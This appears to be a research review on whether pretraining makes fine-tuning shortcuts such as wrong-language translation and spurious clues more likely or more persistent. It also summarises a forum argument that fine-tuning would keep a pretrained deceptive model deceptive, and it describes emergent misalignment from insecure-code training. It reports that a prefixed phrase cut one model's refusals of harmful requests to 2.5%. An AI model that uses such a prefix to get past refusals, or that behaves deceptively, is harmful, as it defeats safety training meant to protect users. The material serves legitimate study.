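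Repeating the test after longer generalisation training would show whether the savings shrink with time. Changing the learning rate would help identify what ends the shortcut. With a constant learning rate one-third as high, wrong-language output should take about three times as long to disappear if consistent updates remove it, and about nine times as long if random drift does.

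## Whether behaviour learned earlier lasts longer

If the translation shortcut does return faster in a pretrained model, the reason might be that a rule is harder to remove when a model has learned it earlier or used it for longer. When the final training phase began, Wang and colleagues' pretrained translator had relied on the shortcut for almost all of its fine-tuning, while the from-scratch model's reliance on it still fluctuated.

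Experiments on training order give mixed support to the idea that behaviour learned earlier lasts longer. The stage at which a model learns something affects how long the model retains it, but the earliest start is often not the best, and models can completely forget the first task they learned. Only one of these experiments tracked a shortcut from an early stage into later ones, and its models were not pretrained on broad data.

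### Equal scores, unequal forgetting

Feng and colleagues' music and chemistry experiment was one of several with the same three stages: pretraining on general web text, training on a smaller target dataset, and fine-tuning on something else. Their main models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The team repeated the central comparison with 1-billion-parameter models and about 20 billion tokens.

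The main variable was λ, the fraction of the target dataset also included in pretraining. With λ = 0, a model first trained on the target data in the second stage, while with λ = 1 it had already trained on all of that data once.

The music datasets contained 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so even the largest made up about 3% of pretraining. For each dataset, a higher λ led to a lower music loss (the error in predicting music text) after 200 million tokens of chemistry, but made almost no difference before that.

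The models with a higher λ had also seen more music text in total. To remove this advantage, Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music data once, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in the second stage. Moving data into pretraining raised the music loss before the chemistry stage but lowered it afterwards. They conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, which makes sense for a developer who cares about both losses. For retention alone, their results seem to favour putting more data in pretraining, since they report that retention improved consistently as λ rose.

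In the smaller models, early exposure improved retention in all four combinations of datasets tested, when models were compared at the same level of performance on the new task. At 1 billion parameters, early exposure helped models retain music text and a modern mixture of instruction data, but it made no noticeable difference to how well they retained FLAN, an older instruction dataset, at a given level of performance on the new task.

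Using dropout or replay in the second stage also helped the smaller models retain what they had learned from the target data, with or without early exposure. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and replay here meant mixing 1% of general web text into the second stage. In the larger models, dropout still helped, but replay did little.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of its instruction examples. The loss rose less on examples that the base model had already predicted well before instruction training. Among examples that the instruction-trained model handled equally well, the loss rose about a quarter as much on these familiar examples as on the others.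 This is only a correlation, and familiar examples may resemble ordinary text more closely. Later training may change the model's predictions on ordinary text less.

Early exposure also changes how the model sees the target data, which are spread thinly through general text in pretraining but make up nearly all of the second stage. Feng and colleagues found that exposure during pretraining helps, but they did not compare mixing the data into the beginning of pretraining with mixing them into the end. The benefit could therefore come from the mixing and not from being early.

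### Features that later training never touches

To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analyse a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. Each of the three stages is a regression task that requires every feature to have a certain strength. Invariant features need the same strength in all three stages. Inconsistent features are active in all three, but need greater strength for the target data than in the other two stages. Specialised features are active only in the target data.

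A network of this kind learns the strongest features first, and in the analysis pretraining stops before it has learned them all. Without early exposure, it never learns the specialised features, because nothing in the pretraining data activates them. If target data make up a share α of pretraining, a specialised feature with strength β in the target data has an effective strength of αβ. The network learns it ahead of an inconsistent feature if

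αβ > (1 − α)σ_pre + ασ_post,

where σ_pre and σ_post are the strengths that the general text and the target data require of the inconsistent feature. With β = 10, σ_pre = 0.2 and σ_post = 1.2, for example, the target data need to make up a little over 2% of pretraining.

The second stage can strengthen an existing feature but cannot create one from exactly zero, because the update to each matrix is multiplied by the other matrix. A network without early exposure must therefore fit the target data by changing its inconsistent features. The final stage changes those features again, and performance on the target data falls. A network with early exposure can use its specialised features, and these stay fixed in the final stage because the new data never activate them.

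The formal version of this argument needs a correction, because one of its assumptions makes σ_post exceed σ_pre by more than 2β, and the condition above can then never hold. The assumption seems unnecessary, since the result about forgetting still follows if the second stage brings the network close enough to its optimum. The features of a real network are also rarely exactly zero, so the analysis shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish that language models work this way.

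The same mechanism would protect an unwanted behaviour. Salman and colleagues' yellow-square bias survived fine-tuning on images without squares for a similar reason. But generalisation training nearly removed the translation shortcut, even in pretrained models, although the training included no French or Japanese input. It should have left unchanged any features that only such input activates, so the result suggests that the shortcut depended largely on features that English input activates too.

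### When the earliest start is not the best

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until that point, each model trained on text with harmful content filtered out.

The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one set of experiments, the researchers also inserted a tag at random points in harmful text. SafeBeam, a cautious way of generating answers, uses this tag. It keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half with the highest predicted probability of being followed by the tag.

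After pretraining, all the models received the same instruction training, which included some safety examples. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Training on these problems can weaken a model's refusals, even though they are unrelated to safety. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model at each stage.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
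|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Text strings optimised to break the model's refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The benefit of starting early was clearest after the mathematics training, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that early exposure protects against later forgetting. With ordinary sampling, though, starting at the very beginning was not best at any stage.

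Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start also meant more safety data. The training mixture included safety data for 600 billion tokens in the 0% model, 480 billion in the 20% model and 240 billion in the 60% model. The 20% model may therefore have held up better than the 60% model because it had twice as much training with safety data. The amount of safety data cannot explain why it also did better than the 0% model. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from training on general text first.

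Small differences between starting points could also be due to chance. The variation reported for ordinary sampling comes from generating answers several times, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the pretraining were repeated.

Timing affected the models' internal states somewhat differently from their answers. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 500 safe and 500 harmful passages to measure how well the models' internal states separated the two. Earlier starts gave better separation, especially when the data included the tag, and starting at 0% with the tag gave the best. However, that model did not give the safest answers under ordinary sampling.

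*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added to the pretraining data text that portrays AI systems favourably. The resulting models were better aligned, and the improvement persisted through later training. Adding the text only in the final 10% of base-model training produced most of the benefit, so for this behaviour, including the text at all seems to have mattered more than including it early.

Repetition limits how early a small dataset should appear in pretraining. If a dataset of 30 million tokens makes up 1% of a 200-billion-token run, the model sees each example about 67 times and may start to memorise the examples instead of learning from them. Introducing the dataset only towards the end can then work better.

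### Early training that hinders later learning

Early training could also matter by making it harder to learn what comes later. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this effect primacy bias. They measure it as

Δ = error after starting on other data − error after starting on the target data,

where both errors are on the target task, and both models go through the same long second phase before the measurement.

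In the image experiments, small networks learned to classify handwritten digits, items of clothing or Japanese characters. Some spent their first 30,000 updates on real images with random labels, and others on correctly labelled images. All then trained for another 120,000 updates. Three-quarters of these used correct labels, and the rest used a new set of random labels.

Small networks first trained on random labels ended up less accurate on the real task than networks of the same size first trained on correct labels. The gap almost disappeared in sufficiently large networks. By the end, the small networks had lost most of their accuracy on the original random labels, so the harm outlasted the behaviour that had caused it. The small networks also tended to reuse the same units for both tasks, while larger networks could use different ones.

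This suggests another way a shortcut might persist. Even after a model stops using the shortcut, the intended rule could be harder for it to learn than for a model that never used the shortcut. However, random labels are an extreme case, because they teach the network almost nothing useful for the real task.

Harwani and Zheng report a similar effect in language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on either English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then on data that was 75% English for the second half. At all three sizes, the models that did not start on English had a higher loss on English than those that did.

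This is weaker evidence for primacy bias, because the models were also trained on different amounts of English. It made up 87.5% of training for the models that started with English and 37.5% for the others. More English would probably have helped the billion-parameter model, which was trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text in all, although Harwani and Zheng consider each phase long enough for the models to have largely stopped improving. A cleaner test would give both groups the same data in a different order.

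Their remedy resembles Feng and colleagues' early exposure. Throughout training, they replaced 30% of the updates with updates on a fixed sample of English text. This reduced the loss on English and the average loss over both kinds of data. But it also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%, so the benefit may again come partly from training on more English.

### A shortcut that outlasted its first task

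*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that an early shortcut can become entrenched. The study adapted LEGO, the artificial reasoning task on which pretrained BERT had avoided a shortcut, but its models started from random weights. Its results therefore concern early training on a narrow task, not pretraining on broad data.

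In this version, each variable's value is one of the six symmetries of a triangle, such as a rotation or a reflection. Each statement defines a new variable by combining the previous one with another symmetry. Reflecting a triangle twice across the same axis returns it to where it started, so each of the three reflections gives a simple task with two states. Redman and colleagues trained models on these three tasks one after another, using chains of four variables, and tested them on chains of up to six.

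One study compared BERT with ALBERT, a similar model that uses the same weights in every layer. After the first task, both models reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable. ALBERT could also solve the fifth and sixth variables, but BERT was no better than chance on them.

To investigate why, Redman and colleagues trained smaller versions with six layers and one attention head per layer. ALBERT attended mostly to the preceding statement, as expected if it works through the chain step by step. BERT's later layers attended mostly to a single token in the first statement, regardless of which variable the model was working out. They interpret this as a shortcut, which would explain why BERT failed on longer chains, although attention patterns alone do not prove what a model is computing.

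Training on the second task reduced accuracy on the first to almost zero in both models, but BERT's suspicious attention pattern weakened only slightly. BERT had apparently kept its method for the first task. As in Luo and colleagues' experiments, the output changed much faster than the method behind it.

Keeping 1% of the old training data almost entirely prevented this forgetting in the smaller models. A small amount of old data can therefore sustain earlier learning even without pretraining, which makes the similar result in translation weaker evidence for a special effect of pretraining. Pretraining may still make models more sensitive to small amounts of old data.

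In a harder test, the models had to combine what they had learned. The three tasks now shared one symmetry, and test chains could move between tasks. After training on the tasks separately, the smaller ALBERT scored about 35% on the fifth variable, a little better than chance. Keeping old data raised its score to almost 60%, but the same model reached 85% when trained on mixed chains from the start.

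Redman and colleagues then combined the tasks gradually. Each new stage included chains that mixed old and new tasks, until the last stage covered the full problem. With this training, ALBERT performed about as well as it did when trained on the full problem from the start. BERT performed worse than it had with full training, although the last stage contained the data it needed. They conclude that BERT's initial training had entrenched the shortcut.

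This is good evidence that early training can limit what a model learns later, even from suitable data, but weaker evidence that the shortcut itself caused this. The attention patterns came from models trained on the separate tasks, not on the gradually combined ones, so BERT may instead have become less able to learn in general, like the small image networks that started on random labels. The difference between BERT and ALBERT shows that the effect depends on the architecture.

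### A useful rule that did not last

Behaviour learned early does not always last longer. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where a good rule was learned early and then lost. The paper uses a version of the SCAN commands in which the training data show "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations but "jump" only on its own. The test consists of commands such as "jump twice", and standard models usually score close to zero.

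Adding more verbs to the training data solved the problem, even though "jump" still appeared only once. With enough examples of other verbs, the models learned to treat a new verb like the rest. Patel and colleagues then tested whether this ability would carry over to the original data. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN training set.

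When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the model generalised "very poorly" to commands with "jump". When the encoder and decoder were frozen and only the embedding and output layers were trained, it generalised almost perfectly. The useful rule was therefore available when fine-tuning began, and nothing in the original data contradicted it, but the fully fine-tuned model did not apply it to the new verb.

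Wang and colleagues' pretrained translation model also lost an intended rule that it had learned first. In both cases, the fine-tuning data fitted another rule equally well.

The SCAN model may not have forgotten the rule entirely. Patel and colleagues suggest that with most weights frozen, the model only had to give "jump" a representation like those of the verbs it had already learned. With all weights free to change, it could have kept the rule for the original verbs while learning "jump" separately. Testing the fine-tuned model on the 50 original verbs would show whether it still applied the rule to them.

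Freezing protects bad rules as well as good ones, so it is not a general solution. Salman and colleagues' yellow-square bias persisted more strongly when they trained only the last layer. A developer who freezes most of a model therefore needs to know that the earlier stage taught it the right rule.

A forum post, *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception*, makes a more speculative argument based on persistence. It considers hypothetical deceptive models, which perform well in training only because this serves some other goal. The post argues that if pretraining produced such a model, fine-tuning would probably leave it deceptive, because the model would work out the new objective before training could change its goal. It also argues that a non-deceptive pretrained model would be more likely to become deceptive than a model trained from scratch, because it would start fine-tuning already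 capable but with the wrong goal. The argument assumes that pretraining gives a model the goal of doing well at the pretraining task, and that this goal lasts until the model understands the new objective. A commenter replied that the first assumption is probably false for language models, which are better described as bundles of heuristics. The second is also uncertain, because early learning did not reliably survive in the LEGO and SCAN experiments.

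## How far the findings carry over to large language models

Large language models readily learn shortcuts from fine-tuning data, and some of them often write in the wrong language. It is still unclear whether pretraining makes either problem worse at this scale, because none of the studies below compares a large pretrained model with one trained from scratch. Most of them can show uptake (that a model learns a shortcut), but they provide much less evidence about strength (whether more pretraining increases reliance on the shortcut) or resistance to removal.

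### Why the direct comparison is missing

Wang and colleagues could train translation models from scratch because they had five million sentence pairs. Developers often fine-tune large language models on only thousands of examples. That can be enough to adapt a model that already knows the languages involved, but a model trained from scratch on so few examples would not learn the languages. It would fail at the task itself, so its errors would reveal little about shortcuts.

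Researchers can compare versions of one model that had different amounts of pretraining, as Warstadt and colleagues did with RoBERTa. If every version gets the same fine-tuning, any difference in shortcut use probably comes from the extra pretraining. This comparison can't show what would happen without pretraining. Comparisons between model sizes or fine-tuning methods are easier to run but provide even less evidence about the effect of pretraining.

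Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, varied the length of pretraining, though not to study shortcuts. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each to follow instructions. After this fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before. They did not see this effect in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

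Saved versions from a single pretraining run also differ in their final learning rate, so Springer and colleagues pretrained their own small models (15 to 90 million parameters) and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they fine-tuned these models at a fixed learning rate, the ones with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. The same was true when they added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning.

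They explain this with a simple linear network that learns one feature at a time. Suppose pretraining requires a feature to have strength 1 and fine-tuning requires strength 3. If the network never learned the feature in pretraining, the feature adds 1² = 1 to the pretraining error, and fine-tuning leaves that unchanged. If the network did learn it, the feature adds no error at first, but fine-tuning moves its strength to 3 and raises the error to (3 − 1)² = 4. Longer pretraining teaches the network more features, so fine-tuning can raise the pretraining error on more of them.

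Springer and colleagues did not measure any shortcut, so their results bear only indirectly on shortcuts and are not evidence of how readily a model picks one up, how strong it is or how hard it is to remove. If an inherited shortcut behaved like the ability to predict web text, longer pretraining would make it easier to disturb, which is the opposite of what the translation results might suggest. But a shortcut could survive while a model's general abilities decline.

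### One word that decides the answer

The clearest evidence of uptake comes from experiments with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune large models. The developer freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it sets the size of the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64 has about 524,000, and one of rank 1 has 8,192.

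Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted irrelevant text, such as a date, into training examples from one class only. In one test, they put a single date in every training film review of one class, then trained a model to classify the reviews. When they added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, the model assigned 98.7% of them to that class. When they linked the date to the other class instead, the model assigned 98.0% to that other class.

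The effect of adapter size on reliance on a clue depended on how much clue text was inserted into the reviews. Reliance here means the rise in a model's accuracy when the test reviews contained the same clue as the training reviews. In a model with 335 million parameters, a single country name raised accuracy by 0.7 points with a rank-1 adapter and 3.0 points with a rank-64 adapter. When country names made up 10% of the length of the affected reviews, the rank-1 adapter gave the larger rise, 8.3 points compared with 3.9. HTML tags gave the same pattern, but single dates did not.

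Sekhsaria and colleagues suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn a rare clue, while a large one has enough to learn the real task alongside an obvious clue. The gains may look small even if a model relies heavily on the clue, because the clue can raise accuracy only on reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong.

Despite extensive pretraining, a 24-billion-parameter model still relied on the shortcut, gaining 12.3 points from the clue. Sekhsaria and colleagues also conclude that longer fine-tuning does not help, but in their smallest model, with heavy insertion, the gain at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. The training data supported the shortcut throughout, so this does not test removal. Because all the models used adapters, the results do not show that LoRA leads to more reliance on shortcuts than ordinary fine-tuning.

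### Sentence structure as a clue

A shortcut can also depend on grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, defined by a sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then tested the models with new wordings and with patterns borrowed from other areas. The table shows how often the instruction-trained versions answered correctly.

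| Model size | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Same question, reworded | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

The largest model gives the best evidence that the models had linked structure to subject area. It did well on reworded questions but failed on most questions that used a pattern from another subject area. The smallest model did badly with any unfamiliar wording, so its result could reflect narrow training instead.

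Shaib and colleagues also conclude that structure can override meaning, because replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed accuracy. This evidence is weaker, since a model asked where Paris is "undefined" might guess "France" because no other answer makes sense. When they kept the structure but inserted random words, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so structure alone was usually not enough for a correct answer.

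Finished models, including GPT-4o, showed similar drops. On a task of judging the sentiment of short texts, accuracy after words were replaced with synonyms was 69% with some prompt patterns and 36% with others. However, the researchers had sorted the patterns by whether the model answered correctly in the first place, so some of the drop would appear even if certain prompts were just harder than others. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data in question.

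The most practical result is that adding a phrase to harmful requests can make a model refuse far fewer of them. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when Shaib and colleagues put a phrase from reasoning exercises in front of each one. They attribute the drop to the absence of refusals in those exercises. That explanation is probably incomplete, because the corresponding phrase from mathematics exercises raised refusals to 48%.

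These experiments show that models can pick up associations from fine-tuning, and the refusal test shows that such an association can interfere with trained safety behaviour. The experiments did not vary the amount of pretraining or include attempts to remove the association.

### Three ways to train on flawed data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested whether the choice of fine-tuning method matters. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared three methods:

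- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the better one.
- **Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO)** uses answers labelled as good or bad.

The researchers added a misleading pattern to either 10% or 90% of the training data. Each cell below shows average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, on a wider range of questions than the training data covered.

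| Task and misleading pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: good answers contain a certain common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: answers are always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Reading questions: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Reading questions: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

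Nine times as much misleading data often made little difference to accuracy. This seems to conflict with the LoRA results, but the measures are different. A model that adds a pointless date to a correct answer has learned the shortcut but loses no accuracy. The shortcut affects these scores only when following it makes the answer wrong, as in the last row. SFT models of all three sizes did very badly in that row, and the largest fell furthest, from 47.2% to 7.0%.

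Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods are often more robust on arithmetic, while SFT does better on reading questions. Most of those differences were already present at 10%, and there was no clean dataset for comparison. SFT also used three passes through the data and a higher learning rate, while the other methods used one pass, so the amount of training may explain part of the gap. The study gives some evidence about whether models pick up shortcuts, but none about how strong the shortcuts are or how hard they are to remove.

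### Preventing a shortcut before it forms

Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this earlier finding as a shortcut. The training examples came from a model instructed to hide security flaws as a malicious programmer would. The task and the malicious character therefore always appeared together, and the fine-tuned model adopted the character outside the task as well. When the examples presented the same kind of code as educational, the broad misbehaviour did not appear, which supports this account.

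Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune an adapter in the ordinary way and let it learn the shortcut.
2. In each weight matrix, find the single direction that accounts for most of the change. This direction is a pair of vectors, u for the output and v for the input (the top singular vectors of the change).
3. Discard the adapter and start again from the pretrained model. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along that direction: g ← g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

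The method relies on the shortcut being more uniform than the task. Insecure code has many forms, so learning to write it changes the weights in many directions, while the malicious character pushes them the same way in every example. If a is the strength of the shortcut's push, m the overall strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions the task is spread over, then with enough data the match between the direction found and the true one is at least about

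1 − 2m / (a√r).

For example, if the task's push is a fifth as strong as the shortcut's and covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A narrow task would break this assumption, and GRASP might then block the task itself.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary → GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32-billion-parameter model) | Misaligned answers: 4.0% → 0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
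| Bad medical advice (1.5 billion) | Misaligned answers: 2.7% → 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial posts (1.5 billion) | Chance of a right-leaning answer on other topics: 47% → 40% | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

In the first experiment, the task score measured how often a model wrote insecure code, and GRASP kept 98% of the ordinary model's score. In the third experiment, the model gave right-leaning answers 34% of the time before fine-tuning, so GRASP prevented a little over half of the shift.

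GRASP prevents new shortcuts from forming but does not remove existing ones. The final model never learns the shortcut because stage three restarts from the pretrained weights. If pretraining had already taught the model an unwanted behaviour along the same direction, GRASP would preserve it and stop fine-tuning from weakening it along that direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues intend to preserve what the model learned along that direction in pretraining, since the model may need it for legitimate purposes.

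One of their comparison methods also shows that blocking a single direction may not be enough. It used labelled examples to find the direction, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. They think the model had learned to encode the character in other directions. With GRASP, the rate was still zero after three passes, but they did not test whether further ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model the shortcut.

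### Translation into the wrong language

Like mBART50, large language models can translate into the wrong language. In *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning*, Zan, Shen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 12,000 sentence pairs that linked English with German, Chinese and Korean. In the six directions that did not involve English, 92.5% of the model's output was in the wrong language, close to the 94.8% that Wang and colleagues reported for their English-centred pretrained translator.

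But LLaMA had an even higher ratio (99.8%) before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on English-centred data did not correct this existing problem, whereas mBART50 learned its shortcut during fine-tuning.

*The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (Stap and Monz, 2025) is the closest parallel to the six-language experiment. Stap and Monz fine-tuned TowerBase-7B on the ten directions between English and five other languages, then tested all 30 directions among the six. TowerBase is a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on data that included translated text. It wrote in the correct language for these directions both before and after the English-centred fine-tuning.

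The quality scores confirm that there was no collapse. Every wrong-language translation was scored as zero, and the average over the 30 directions was 0.876 out of 1. If the 20 untrained directions had produced the wrong language 95% of the time, the average could not have exceeded about 0.37.

Fine-tuning on English-centred data does not always produce the shortcut in a large pretrained model. In both studies, the model behaved much as it had before fine-tuning, perhaps because the fine-tuning was light. Stap and Monz used about 2,000 sentences per direction, compared with a million in Wang and colleagues' experiment. TowerBase's earlier training on translation probably also helped, as similar training seems to have done for M2M.

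When TowerBase translated between six languages outside its main set, including Czech, Icelandic and Japanese, 65% of its output was in the wrong language before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all 30 directions among its six main languages lowered this to 31%, although none of those directions involved the less familiar languages. Fine-tuning on all 132 directions among the 12 languages eliminated the problem. Poor knowledge of a language therefore seems to be part of the cause, though it was not an obvious factor in the mBART50 experiments.

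The wording of the instruction also affects how often a large language model translates into the wrong language, much as the placement of the tag did in translation models. In *Towards Boosting Many-to-Many Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), one prompt format gave an off-target ratio of 5.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.3% in a 13-billion-parameter one, while another gave 0.1% and 16.6%. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that instructions full of errors led to more output in the wrong language.

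Zan and colleagues removed the problem from LLaMA with surprisingly little training. They took correct translations, replaced the instruction with one naming a different language, and trained the model to consider the translation unlikely. Each such example adds a penalty of

−log(1 − P),

where P is the probability of the translation under the mismatched instruction. The penalty is about 2.3 if P is 0.9 but only about 0.1 if P is 0.1. After 100 steps with eight examples each, the off-target ratio had fallen from 92.5% to 0.3%.

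The shortcut disappeared even though the model continued to train on English-centred translations that supported it during those steps. Wang and colleagues had found that 0.1% of the supporting examples were enough to sustain the shortcut, but they never penalised it. Zan and colleagues' result is evidence that the shortcut does not strongly resist removal, at least when the training data directly contradict it. In a separate experiment, however, 89% of translations from English into Japanese were still in the wrong language after training with the method. Zan and colleagues suspect that LLaMA's limited vocabulary for non-Western languages is the cause.

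### Replying in the wrong language

A chatbot can also answer an Arabic question in English, a failure that researchers call language confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) tested the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B in 15 languages. It found that 36.5% of the model's responses were entirely in the right language, compared with 96.8% for a version with multilingual instruction training.

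To see where the failure occurred, Nie and colleagues converted the model's internal state at each layer into predictions of the next word. English words dominated the early and middle layers, whatever the language of the question. Words in the right language overtook them in the last few layers in successful responses, but not in failed ones. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) gives an example of a similar mixture of English and the target language in the middle layers during translation.

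This points to a different main cause from the one in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where models drifted into whichever language was the centre. In large language models, English seems to be a default that comes from pretraining and English instruction data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) found a strong bias towards English in text generated by open models, even ones designed to be multilingual. However, none of these studies varied the share of English in pretraining or fine-tuned a large model on data centred on another language, so it is not certain that the two causes are separate.

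The two problems may still have something in common. In ordinary text, the next word is nearly always in the same language as the words before it, so a language model rarely needs an instruction to choose the language. The tag was redundant in mBART50's pretraining for a similar reason. This could help explain why models follow explicit language instructions poorly, but it would not explain English replies to Arabic questions, because continuing in the language of the input would produce a reply in Arabic.

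Random sampling also contributes to language confusion. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo2-7B questions in Korean. At a low temperature, which favours likelier words, 94% of its sentences were almost entirely in Korean, compared with only 30% at a high temperature. Temperature would have less effect if the model were following a fixed rule of writing English.

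Lee and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem with a fine-tuning method that penalises answers in the wrong language. They argue that ordinary training lacks such a penalty, and found that models became better at predicting mixed-language text throughout pretraining. But in their tests, ordinary fine-tuning on Korean answers worked almost as well, so the penalty may not be necessary.

These corrections show that wrong-language replies are easy to suppress, but they don't show that the underlying tendency is gone. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that when Qwen3-8B switched languages, a word in the right language was among its three most likely choices 99.3% of the time, so a small change in probabilities can correct the output. The paper's method blocks words from unwanted languages as the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged.
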